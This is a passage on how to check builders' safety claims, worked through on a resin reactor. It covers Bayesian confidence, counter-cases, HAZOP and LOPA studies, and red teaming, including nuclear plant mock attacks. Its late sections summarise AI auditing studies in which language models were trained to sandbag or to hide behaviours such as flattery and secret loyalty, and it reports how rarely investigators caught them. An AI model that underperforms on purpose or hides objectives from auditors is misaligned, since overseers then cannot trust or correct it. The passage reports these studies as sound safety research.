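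Builders find that second probability hard to estimate because they can account only for failures they can imagine. Suppose the reactor's designers think the vent could be too narrow only because of a slip in the gas calculation. Their test would nearly always reveal such a slip, so they put the chance that an inadequate system passes at 0.05 and raise their belief to 0.99. Now suppose that a slip explains only 40 per cent of inadequate vents and froth explains the other 60 per cent. In a half-full vessel, a system with the froth problem would pass as often as a sound one. The true chance that an inadequate system passes is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.59, and the designers' belief should rise only to 0.87. Although they used the formula correctly, their remaining doubt is about a tenth of what it should be.

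### Putting a number on the whole argument

If every step in a safety case is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, builders can calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole case by multiplying together their confidence in each claim. Twenty claims that are each 99 per cent certain give 82 per cent confidence in the top claim, and twenty at 95 per cent give only 36 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that when a case depends on 15 to 25 claims rated "high", the result might count only as "medium". This is a useful warning to builders who feel sure of a long argument because each part looks sound.

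Real safety cases rarely meet these conditions, and researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. They found that supporters usually present one worked example with a plausible answer, which cannot show that the method gives good answers in general. They tried to reproduce each example, then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible result, and found such cases for nine of the twelve methods.

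One of the other three was a Bayesian method that Hobbs had proposed with a colleague. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the method works, and Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a method. QNX later found that it no longer needed a Bayesian network once its engineers recorded their doubts in words.

One of the nine methods came from Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, and part of it is worth keeping. They ask a reviewer to give separate ratings for how strongly she believes that a piece of evidence is sufficient and that it is insufficient. She might answer 0.5 and 0.2, leaving 0.3 for uncertainty. Ayoub and colleagues want both ratings because a reviewer who looks only for weaknesses can develop the opposite bias and reject evidence that is good enough.

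Combining the ratings is more dangerous. Under their rule for independent evidence, two ratings of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) produce a belief of 0.69 that the evidence is sufficient, and three produce 0.80. If all three ratings come from tests on a half-full vessel, the second and third tests add almost nothing about froth, and the higher figure is unjustified. A manager who sees only the 0.80 can't tell. She would learn much more from a written defeater stating that nobody has tested a full vessel.

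### Building a counter-case

A list of defeaters challenges a safety case at many separate points, while a counter-case joins them into a full argument for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write the counter-case, because its members might see the system differently and find unexpected defeaters.

They also note that if the second team starts from nothing, its argument may be structured so differently that many of its objections have no bearing on the builders' case. They therefore suggest that the second team derive its first draft from the builders' document. Defeaters that the builders have answered become claims again, and the builders' claims become a source of new defeaters.

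1. The second team states the opposite of the top claim: in at least one credible runaway, the pressure in the vessel exceeds 6 bar.
2. It reopens the defeaters that the builders closed. They had dismissed the March peak of 7 bar because the September test went well. The second team claims instead that the March result describes the real system.
3. It reverses the builders' claims and asks what would have to happen for the reversed version to be true. If the vent calculation does not predict the pressure, perhaps something other than gas is leaving the vessel.
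4. It looks for evidence that connects these claims. Suppose the test records show that the small test vessel was 85 per cent full in March and 50 per cent full in September. Froth would reach the vent in the fuller vessel and stay below it in the other, which would explain both results.
5. It names a test that would settle the matter, such as repeating the September test with the vessel 85 per cent full.

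The second team needs only one strong defeater and doesn't have to show that every fault is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one weak point while a defender must protect them all. Until the repeat test is run, the counter-case proves only that the safety case has not shown the system to be safe, because froth is a good explanation of the two results but there could be others. A peak above 6 bar in the repeat test would make the counter-case evidence that the system itself is unsafe.

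A counter-case derived from the builders' document may miss hazards the builders make no claims about. If no claim covers where vapour from the catch tank goes, reversing the claims will not reveal that it drifts towards the control room. The second team should therefore also spend some time on the plant's drawings and test records before it reads the safety case.

A team that sets out to show that a system is unsafe can also become biased. By Leveson's reasoning, the team will find evidence that the system is unsafe whether or not it is. Someone who wrote neither the safety case nor the case against it should judge between them.

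In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby said the usefulness of counter-cases still needed evaluating. Outside researchers have since written counter-cases against a safety case from the AI developer Google DeepMind. Researchers could set up a controlled test without much difficulty by planting flaws in several safety cases, asking some teams to write counter-cases and others to carry out an ordinary review of the same length, and counting the flaws found and the false alarms in each group.

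Bloomfield and Rushby also hoped for software that would help to find defeaters and construct counter-cases. Researchers have begun to use language models for this, with methods such as CoDefeater. Fear of losing a job at the plant or embarrassing colleagues doesn't affect a model's output, and the model may have learned from published accident reports that some resins froth. But its information about this particular system comes only from the builders, so it could not identify the different fill levels unless somebody included the test records. The preliminary finding that ChatGPT-4.0 favoured confirmatory software tests is another reason not to assume that a model will find what the builders missed. If it produces 200 plausible doubts, somebody still has to decide which of them matter.

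### Who may close a defeater

That decision often falls to the builders, who can dismiss their own doubts as easily as they dismissed the March test. Hobbs reports that most of the doubts QNX's engineers raised were eliminated. This could mean that the engineers were careful and the product was sound, or that the engineers were too easily satisfied.

The number of defeaters may even be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence in a case to reflect how many defeaters a team has dealt with and how serious they were. A team could write down fifty trivial defeaters, close them quickly and appear thorough. It also has a reason to leave out a serious defeater that might delay the launch. To discourage this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software could automatically lower confidence in any claim that nobody has challenged, although a team could get around this with easy challenges too.

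The likelihood ratio can help decide whether an answer is good enough to close a defeater. In the premortem, the reactor's designers answered the worry about a narrow vent by repeating their calculation, which gives the same result whether or not the mixture froths, so the ratio is 1 and the defeater should stay open. A test with the vessel 85 per cent full would give very different results depending on whether the mixture froths, and could close the defeater. Builders can apply this rule themselves, but they may overestimate how well their answer separates the two possibilities, for the same reason they overestimated their test.

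A sensible arrangement would let builders raise doubts freely and answer them, but have someone else decide whether each answer is good enough. The person who raised a doubt could have a veto over marking it as resolved. But her manager may pressure her to withdraw the doubt, and she may share the assumption that makes the answer look convincing. If a doubt concerns a failure that could burst the vessel, the person who closes it should come from outside the building team and understand the chemistry.

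An outsider may not have time to examine every answer, and a random sample can easily miss the wrong ones. Suppose the builders have closed 27 defeaters, two of them wrongly, and the outsider would recognise a bad answer if she read it. If she checks nine at random, she has a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two and about a 10 per cent chance of finding both. She would do better to start with the serious defeaters that the builders closed without any new test or measurement. If there are six of these and both mistakes are among them, she will find both by reading six answers. She can do this only if the builders keep closed defeaters in the safety case, with the reason for closing each one and the name of the person who decided.

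## Team hazard studies in process plants

Premortems and defeaters depend on what people happen to think of. Chemical companies try to reduce this dependence with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through the whole plant and asks the same set of questions about each part. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces the method to 1963, when three people at the British company ICI met regularly for several months to examine the design of a new phenol plant. HAZOP is now the best-known form of process hazard analysis, the general term for studies of how a plant could cause harm. US regulations have required such an analysis for some processes with highly hazardous chemicals since the early 1990s.

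Designers usually take part in a HAZOP, so it shows how far a set procedure can correct their judgement of their own system. Engineers have also used HAZOP long enough for researchers to compare its findings with accidents and with other methods.

### A HAZOP of the resin reactor

The team leader divides the plant drawings into sections called nodes, and the team writes down what each node is supposed to do. It then combines this intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team lists its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. If the safeguards seem inadequate, the team recommends an action. Two entries for the reactor might look like this.

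| Step | Cooling jacket | Vent pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Carry cooling water around the vessel | Carry gas to the catch tank |
| Guide word | No | As well as |
| Deviation | No water flows | Liquid enters the pipe along with the gas |
| Cause | The pump fails | Operators overfill the vessel |
| Consequence | Runaway reaction | Pressure falls too slowly, and the vessel may burst |
| Safeguards | Temperature alarm, relief system | A switch stops filling at the maximum level |
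| Action | Install a spare pump | None |

The guide words do more than any other part of the procedure to make a team consider failure. In the premortem, nobody had a reason to mention liquid in the vent pipe. Here, "as well as" makes the designers discuss it even though none of them is worried about it, and they correctly conclude that the vessel could burst. But the only cause they can think of is overfilling, which the level switch prevents. Nobody asks whether a correctly filled vessel could froth, because theguide words give a team no way to tell when its list of causes is complete.

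The designers also list the relief system as a safeguard against lost cooling, which is an easy entry to write for a team that designed the vent. But the safety case still has to prove that the relief system is adequate.

The wording of the intention matters too. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022) explains that HAZOP assumes problems show up as deviations from normal operation. A vent that is too narrow can carry gas as its designers intended and still let the vessel burst. If the team wrote the intention as "keep the vessel below 6 bar in a runaway", the guide word "less" would prompt it to ask why the vent might relieve too little pressure. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns against taking deviations from a standard list by rote, because the team is then likely to miss important ones.

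A real hazard study went wrong in much the same way before an explosion injured two contract workers at Shell's petrochemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in June 2014. According to Primatech's *Can Cognitive Biases Cause Process Safety Incidents?*, analysts had looked for dangerous reactions but relied on a general, untested belief that the one behind the explosion could not occur. Laboratory tests afterward found two reactions that gave off heat. Primatech suspects biases such as groupthink and deference to authority. Ignorance would explain the mistake just as well, and an experiment beforehand would have been a good remedy for either.

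### Ranking how likely an accident is

Many teams also rate each scenario for severity and likelihood, and the ratings influence which safeguards the company pays for. This step leaves far more room for bias than the guide words do, because teams often have no good data on rare events and have to rely on judgement.

In *Influencing the Human and Organisational Factors in Process Safety Risk Assessments*, Groot (2019) reviewed several assessments at his own company, the resin maker DSM. He found that people avoided the highest and lowest likelihood ratings, which is called centring bias. This could make a reactor pump failure that happens every year look rarer than it is. Groot also thought that news of a recent accident at a nearby site could distort ratings, even if that site had different safeguards. He gives no counts and describes the number of reports as limited, so his review is better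 evidence that these errors occur than of how common they are.

Most writing on bias in hazard studies is expert advice. Baybutt (2015), in *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA*, lists 17 psychological influences and matches some of them to decisions that teams make. For example, the first likelihood anyone suggests can anchor the team's estimate, so Baybutt advises the leader to speak last. He also recommends a devil's advocate. The advice is sensible and often has support from general psychology, but listing possible biases doesn't show how many hazards they cause teams to miss.

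Voting is one way to keep early opinions from spreading. Kang, Sherwin and Tze (2019), in *The Influence of Cognitive and Motivational Biases While Establishing Consensus*, describe a procedure in which participants vote on a scenario's severity and likelihood before discussing it in detail, then vote again afterward. The first vote preserves disagreement, as private estimates do. If an operator changes her vote after the discussion, the leader should ask why, since she may have learned something or may have given way to the chief designer.

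Teams rule out some scenarios before voting on them. Miller and Lakhani, who are also consultants, say that teams often dismiss severe accidents as "double jeopardy", meaning that two independent failures would have to happen at once. Suppose the reactor runs 500 batches a year, the stirrer stops in one batch in 1,000, and operators add a double dose of catalyst in one in 1,000. If the two events are unrelated, they should coincide about once in 2,000 years. But a stopped stirrer can make the reaction look slow, and operators may respond by adding more catalyst. If they add a double dose one time in ten when the stirrer stops, the two events will coincide about once in 20 years.

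Miller and Lakhani suggest starting from the consequence when nobody can name a cause. As in a premortem, the team assumes that the bad event has happened, but then asks how anyone would detect it and limit the harm. The designers would assume that liquid has entered the vent pipe even though the vessel was filled correctly. Even if they couldn't explain how, they might ask for a wider vent or a test.

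### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) replaces some of these ratings with rough numbers. The team takes one cause and one consequence from the HAZOP, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. It then compares the result with the company's target. The team may count two safeguards separately only if no single failure can disable both.

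Suppose the reactor loses cooling once in ten years. When a temperature alarm goes off, an operator adds an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction, but this step fails one time in ten. An automatic system that adds the inhibitor also fails one time in ten, and the relief system fails one time in 100. The company will accept one burst in 10,000 years.

| What the team assumes | Calculation | Expected bursts |
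|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 100,000 years |
| The alarm and the automatic system share a sensor, so they count as one | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| They share a sensor, and the vent is too narrow for froth | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 | One in 100 years |

The reactor passes easily in the top row, barely passes in the middle row, and fails by a factor of 100 in the bottom row. Small errors from optimism also multiply. If the designers' figure for each of the four events in the top row is half what it should be, their answer will be 16 times too low.

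Groot found safeguards in his company's assessments that were not truly independent. An outsider who isn't an expert on resin can check for this by tracing each safeguard back to its sensor, its power supply and the person who has to act. The relief system's figure of "one in 100" is harder to check. The designers might take it from records of discs that failed to burst, but those records don't show whether the vent behind the disc is wide enough.

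### How many hazards the studies find

Researchers can compare a hazard study's findings with later accidents, another method's findings, or a second team's findings. In his 1985 doctoral thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas made all three comparisons for HAZOP and for a method of analysing manual work. He concluded that both methods produced a great deal of useful information but had obvious gaps. He attributed many of the gaps to the way the methods search for hazards, which relies more on rules of thumb than on a strict procedure.

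The best figures come from a later Finnish study. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven process plants and added 18 from a databank. For each event, they judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified.

| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
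|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66 per cent |
| Human actions | 49 per cent |
| Management and information | 33 per cent |
| All types | 55 per cent |

These figures cover other methods as well as HAZOP, and they depend on what the evaluators thought a team would have noticed. The evaluators knew how each accident had happened, so the curse of knowledge may have made the figures too high. Even so, the methods would have missed nearly half of the factors. Among the hardest to identify were design errors, maintenance errors and misreading the state of the process. In one such misreading, described in an accident bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a supervisor and operators at an Equilon plant wrongly concluded that a drum was cool inside because its bottom flange was cool.

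Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, investigated how complete a risk analysis was while a company built and ran a chemical plant. Rouhiainen (1993), in *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, compared four safety analyses with operating experience and found several typical weaknesses. In response, he proposed a method that a company could use to check the quality of an analysis before an accident happens.

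In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOPs of three oil and gas facilities with a method he promotes, in which the leader follows the flow through the plant and lists possible failures before the team meets. His method listed 1,682 causes of trouble, compared with 822 in the HAZOPs. At two of the facilities, he prepared only the list, without a full team review.

A longer list may contain more trivial causes, but some of the omissions were serious. Two of the HAZOPs did not consider fire at all. At the largest facility, a refinery's coking unit, the HAZOP team assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, whereas MacGregor's method included a check on site. The recommendations for that unit are stronger evidence than the number of causes. Causes that only his method identified led to 111 recommendations, and those that only the HAZOP identified led to 27.

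Accident investigations also show that hazard studies miss scenarios. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), Kaszniak used CSB investigations to show how companies misapply these studies and leave hazards undetected or underestimated. According to MacGregor's summary, the 21 accidents involved killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing failure was that the hazard analysis did not identify a credible cause.

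That doesn't show how often HAZOP fails, because investigations don't cover the accidents it prevented. Missed scenarios are also rarely the only problem behind an accident. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* describes an analysis of 68 CSB investigations that found an average of five problems per accident. Problems with non-routine work and safeguards were among the most common.

Defenders of HAZOP blame the way companies use it. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says teams usually miss scenarios because the client did not agree to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during non-routine operation. The consultancy has an interest in longer studies, but the analysis of the 68 investigations supports its concern about non-routine work. The reactor's HAZOP should therefore cover both a normal batch and what operators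 do when they restart a stopped stirrer.

### When several teams analyse the same plant

Teams that identify the same hazard can still disagree about how dangerous it is. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and HSE separately analysed a real ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams all identified the most important hazards, though the scenarios they chose differed considerably in detail. Their estimates of risk were much further apart.

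| What the teams estimated | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the connection to a tanker truck breaks or comes loose | Once in 7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| How far ammonia from a burst pressurised tank could reach at a concentration that kills 1 per cent of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average radius of the area where a resident's yearly risk of death is at least 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |

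Some of the disagreement came from missing facts that the plant's staff could have supplied. For one pipe, the highest estimate of how often it would break was 20,000 times the lowest. When the teams all used the same pipe length and hours of operation, the gap fell to a factor of about six. But the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of between 15 and 250 in seven of the other ten scenarios, and by a factor of more than 600 in the remaining three.

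The largest remaining gap between estimates was for the truck connection, a factor of about 14,000. One team split the accident into four possible causes, including a truck driving off too early and a faulty flange. It found failure data for only one cause and had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may have been, but nobody knew the true frequency, and a team can also get a low figure by leaving out causes it has no data on.

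The six teams that used probabilities agreed much better on the order of the risks, and all six considered a burst truck tank the least likely accident. The seventh team counted how many safeguards would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, and produced a very different ranking. A company can therefore have some confidence in a team's view of which hazard to fix first, even if it distrusts the team's numbers. A safety case usually needs more than a ranking, though, because it claims that the risk is low enough.

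None of these analysts had designed the plant, so the project measured disagreement among outsiders, not designers' bias. But if competent outsiders' estimates can differ by a factor of 100, designers who want a low figure can find a respectable source of failure data that gives them one. The reactor's designers should name the data they used and show how the answer changes with other reasonable choices.

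Teams also tend to underestimate this uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. Getting a second team's estimate is therefore a better way to gauge the uncertainty than asking the builders how sure they are.

### Who should be on the team

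No study appears to have compared HAZOP teams with and without the designers. The closest evidence comes from cases that show what different people contributed.

At one of MacGregor's facilities, the HAZOP included five causes missing from the list he had prepared from the drawings. They concerned equipment locations, maintenance and how often workers cleaned a pipeline, and only operations or maintenance staff could have identified them. At another facility, the presence of design engineers helped the HAZOP team notice that the points where methanol entered the pipework lacked injection fittings. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that Trevor Kletz, one of the engineers present when the method began, was impressed by software that carries out a HAZOP from plant drawings. But he warned that a team member may know of a serious hazard that the drawings do not show.

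The ASSURANCE teams identified the main hazards using documents, answers to their questions and a single site visit. This suggests that outsiders can do much of this work without the designers at an ammonia store, where the dangers are well known. A new resin that froths would be a harder test. The gap in the pipe estimates also shows that outsiders can make large errors when they lack basic facts about the plant.

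Designers should therefore attend the study but not lead it. *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, recommends a leader who is as impartial as reasonably possible and in front of whom people feel comfortable speaking up. For the reactor, that could be an engineer from another company who has led many HAZOPs. She doesn't need to know the resin, but she must be willing to ask why overfilling is the only cause listed for liquid in the vent pipe, and to keep the entry open until someone has evidence.

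Operators can challenge the design differently because they know how people actually run the plant, but they may keep quiet. MacGregor suggests that an operator who thinks a drawing shows a valve in the wrong position may say nothing because she is unsure or assumes another safeguard covers it. The leader can ask her to describe how she runs a batch before the designers explain how she should. As in the premortem, the team also needs a chemist who knows similar mixtures.

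A HAZOP team may find fewer causes as it tires. At one of MacGregor's facilities, the team found about as many causes as his method did in the first two nodes, but only 39 per cent as many in the third and 20 per cent in the fourth. He suggests that fatigue or lack of time explains the decline. A second facility showed no decline, so the evidence is mixed, but Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting sessions to half a day. The leader could also schedule the review of the relief system for a morning early in the study.

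### A fresh team at revalidation

Plants change, and companies tend to repeat their HAZOPs every five years, according to Pasman and Rogers. This repeat, or revalidation, is a chance to bring in people who were not in the original study. If the same designers reread their old worksheet, they will probably accept "overfilling" again.

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared 16 HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the plants' drawings. The share of existing safeguards that teams listed varied with the leader's experience and tended to rise at later revalidations. More complete lists do not prove that the teams found more hazards. A longer list could make a plant look safer if the team gives credit for each safeguard without checking that it works independently.

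The two reviews of MacGregor's coking unit come closest to testing a fresh team, because only one operator took part in both. The second team found 1,024 new causes but missed 95 that the first had found, which is a reason to keep the old worksheet. The method also changed between reviews, so the comparison cannot show how much the new people contributed.

A fresh team could start by studying a few important nodes without seeing the designers' entries, then compare the two lists. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose the designers' team listed 40 hazards, the fresh team lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The fresh team has found 60 per cent of the designers' hazards. If it has also found 60 per cent of all hazards, the total is about 50. Together the teams have found 46, so both have missed about four.

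This estimate assumes that a hazard the designers missed is no harder for the fresh team to find than any other. That assumption fails if both teams share a mistaken belief, such as that this resin doesn't froth. Their lists will then overlap more than they should, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. The fresh team should therefore include someone who has worked with different resins and should ask for a test of any unchecked belief about the mixture.

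## Red teaming the system and its safeguards

A hazard study can end with a request to test whether the resin froths. A red team, a group assigned to make a system or its safeguards fail in practice, would run that test itself under the conditions most likely to cause failure. A reviewer of the reactor's safety case checks whether the vent calculation supports the claim, whereas a red team looks for a recipe, fill level and fault that the safety case allows, then uses them to try to push a test vessel past its limit. If it succeeds, the claim is false, even if the argument for it looked sound.

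Chemical plants already do something similar to red teaming. In a proof test, technicians trigger a shutdown system to check that it works. In an unannounced drill, managers stage an emergency without warning the workers on shift. Unlike technicians running a proof test, who check only for the failures its author listed, a red team can look for others.

### From choosing a claim to retesting

A red team exercise has five steps, and builders can weaken each of them, often without meaning to.

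| Step | At the reactor | How the builders could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | The vessel stays below 6 bar in every credible runaway | Offer an easier claim, such as that the disc bursts at 3 bar |
| Set scope and access | The team may use any permitted recipe and fill level, and sees every test record | Rule out full vessels, or leave out the March result |
| Attack | The team tries combinations of faults in a test vessel | Allow only two days |
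| Report | The team describes each failure and how to repeat it | Call the conditions unrealistic and dismiss the failure |
| Retest | The team attacks the repaired system | Repeat only the attack that worked |

Narrowing the red team's scope may do the most damage because it is hard to notice afterwards. If the designers exclude vessels more than half full, an honest and skilful red team could work for weeks and never see froth. The safety case should therefore list what the team was not allowed to try.

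Builders are sometimes right to dismiss a finding. If the red team filled the vessel beyond its permitted maximum, the failure would not disprove the claim. Both sides should agree what counts as a failure before the attack, and somebody outside both teams should settle disputes. When the red team retests a fix, it should also look for new problems the fix has caused. A wider vent might keep the vessel below 6 bar but send so much liquid to the catch tank that it overflows.

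### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

From 1991 to 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran exercises in which mock attackers tried to get past a power plant's guards and simulate sabotage. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the reports on 80 of these exercises in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003). The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice, and many used the time to train their guards, add barriers or bring in more people. Of the 45 plants that strengthened their defences in this way, 10 (22 per cent) failed at least once to stop the attackers, compared with 19 (54 per cent) of the 35 that relied on the defences in their security plans.

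Better-run plants may have been more likely to prepare, so preparation may not explain the whole gap. The reports also seem to have missed much of the preparation. They mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, plants used more guards than their security plans required, by an average of 80 per cent. If the official was right, many of the 35 supposedly unprepared plants had extra guards too, and normal defences might have failed even more often. Plants could remove the extra protection after the exercise.

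The attackers were managers, off-duty guards, and guards from other companies' plants. GAO pointed out that some of them may have wanted the defenders to win. The attackers carried rubber guns, and employees of the plant's owner had to decide whether each imaginary shot had hit.

The NRC later fixed several of these problems. By the time of GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC gave plants only 8 to 12 weeks' notice and used laser equipment that recorded hits and attackers trained in military tactics. GAO's auditors watched three inspections and still saw weaknesses. At one, an employee made gestures during a safety check that may have shown the guards which targets to protect. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have to show that its inner ones worked.

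Two exercises at one of these plants show why retesting matters. In the first, attackers appeared to reach their targets in two of three scenarios, although problems with the exercise left some doubt. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, including raised guard posts and more cameras. After the second exercise, the NRC concluded that the plant's defense was adequate.

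Failures are now much rarer. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one marginal and two ineffective. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises. Plants' defences, the assumed threat and the exercises have changed since the 1990s, so these counts can't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming.

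Plant owners will soon have more control over the exercises. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners gave owners a larger role in developing scenarios and decided that, after the inspection cycle ending in 2028, the NRC will observe an exercise the owner runs instead of running its own. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, the staff's proposal would let an owner draft the scenario, subject to NRC approval, and would cut annual inspection hours for these exercises from 287 to between 149 and 170.

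Lyman (2026) objects in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that owners who run their own exercises have too many chances to tilt them in the guards' favour. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has campaigned for stricter nuclear security, but the auditors' findings from the 1990s support his concern. The commissioners want the NRC to adjust its oversight promptly if performance declines, but the NRC would have to detect that decline partly from exercises that the owners had designed.

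### Insiders, outsiders and access

A red team can come from inside or outside the organisation that built the system. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, calls the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Its authors relied on their own experience and on examples, not on controlled comparisons of teams. They thought the main difficulty was balancing independence with interaction. A team that works closely with the builders may start telling them what they want to hear, while a distant one may misunderstand the system or be ignored.

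One of the board's examples is a navy programme that has looked for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its staff can see the details of the submarines, and they answer to a senior official outside the submarine programme who can order changes. The board credits principles like these with keeping the programme effective for so long.

The missile defence programme instead gave small groups of young officers and civilian engineers no classified information. They used commercial software and electronics to design, and often build, devices to defeat the defences, and several of these worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. But the Defense Science Board could not tell whether their work much affected the programme. Outsiders with little access can evidently produce real challenges, but someone with authority must be required to respond to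 them.

How much access a red team should have depends on the kind of failure. If the danger is sabotage, a test with limited access can show what an attacker without inside information could do. But an accident doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and the resin can froth even if nobody is aware of the risk. Withholding test records from the reactor's red team would therefore weaken the exercise without making it more realistic.

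A red team can also lose its independence during an exercise. A 2002 war game, Millennium Challenge, was supposed to give the opposing force some freedom to choose its own actions. After hearing from the person who played the opposing commander, the Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers' scripting had prevented this. The reactor's managers would be restricting the red team in the same way if they stopped it whenever a test began to go badly.

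A mixed team, as in a HAZOP, could combine the builders' knowledge with the outsiders' different assumptions, provided that an outsider leads it and the designers can veto an attack only on safety grounds.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

Nobody knows how many weaknesses the mock attackers at nuclear plants missed, because the total was unknown. Planting flaws solves this problem. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this by giving a language model a hidden objective and having teams search for it without knowing what it was.

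In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models designed to look suspicious, so that they could count false alarms too. One team prepared five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have, and three were harmless. Three or four investigators had to work out which were which.

| What the investigators could do | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
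|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Also train the models further | Another 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the investigators missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. When they were allowed to train the models, they found the one they had missed but still misclassified three of the five. Taylor and colleagues warn that a test with one team and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate.

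Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got larger numbers by using an AI system as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and most of the models rarely admitted to their behaviour. In each run, the investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to produce varied prompts.

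More access did not always help. Tools for examining a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models trained from examples of the behaviour. One such tool reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes made little use of a tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A red team that receives thousands of test records from the builders also needs time and someone who can interpret them.

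The chance of success also depended heavily on the behaviour. When it could only chat with the models, the investigator identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read conversations that Petri, another automated auditor, had held with the models, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in 37. Adding Petri's conversations slightly lowered the overall success rate, to 30.9 per cent, but they would still be useful to anyone worried about deference.

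### Estimating what two teams missed

Builders can't plant every kind of flaw, but they can have two red teams attack the same system separately and use the overlap to estimate how many real ones remain, as a plant can with two HAZOP lists. The formula is:

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

If team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, and 6 of these were found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four have not been found.

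A shared blind spot can make this estimate far too low. Suppose the system has ten further flaws that involve froth, and both teams believe the resin doesn't froth. Neither team finds any of the ten, so the counts stay at 12, 10 and 6 and the estimate at 20. But the real total is 30, so 14 flaws remain unfound instead of four.

The estimate can be too low even if every flaw can be found. Suppose 10 of the 30 flaws are easy to find and 20 are hard. Team A finds 9 easy flaws and 3 hard ones, and team B finds 8 easy and 2 hard. Because both teams find mostly the easy flaws, they would have seven or eight in common on average, and the estimate would be only about 16. If the teams have different specialities, such as one attacking the chemistry and the other the electronics, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.

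Builders can also influence the estimate when they decide which findings describe the same flaw. If they match two more pairs, the overlap rises from 6 to 8 and the estimated total falls to 15. The teams would then have found 14 different flaws, so only one would appear to remain. Someone outside the team that built the system should match the findings, preferably without seeing how each decision changes the estimate.

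### When an attack fails

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be sound or the team may have been unable to find the flaw. Suppose the designers are 70 per cent sure that the relief system has no serious flaw, and the red team raises no false alarms. How much more confident the designers should be after a failed attack depends on how likely the team was to find a serious flaw if there was one.

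| Team's chance of finding a serious flaw | Justified confidence after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent |

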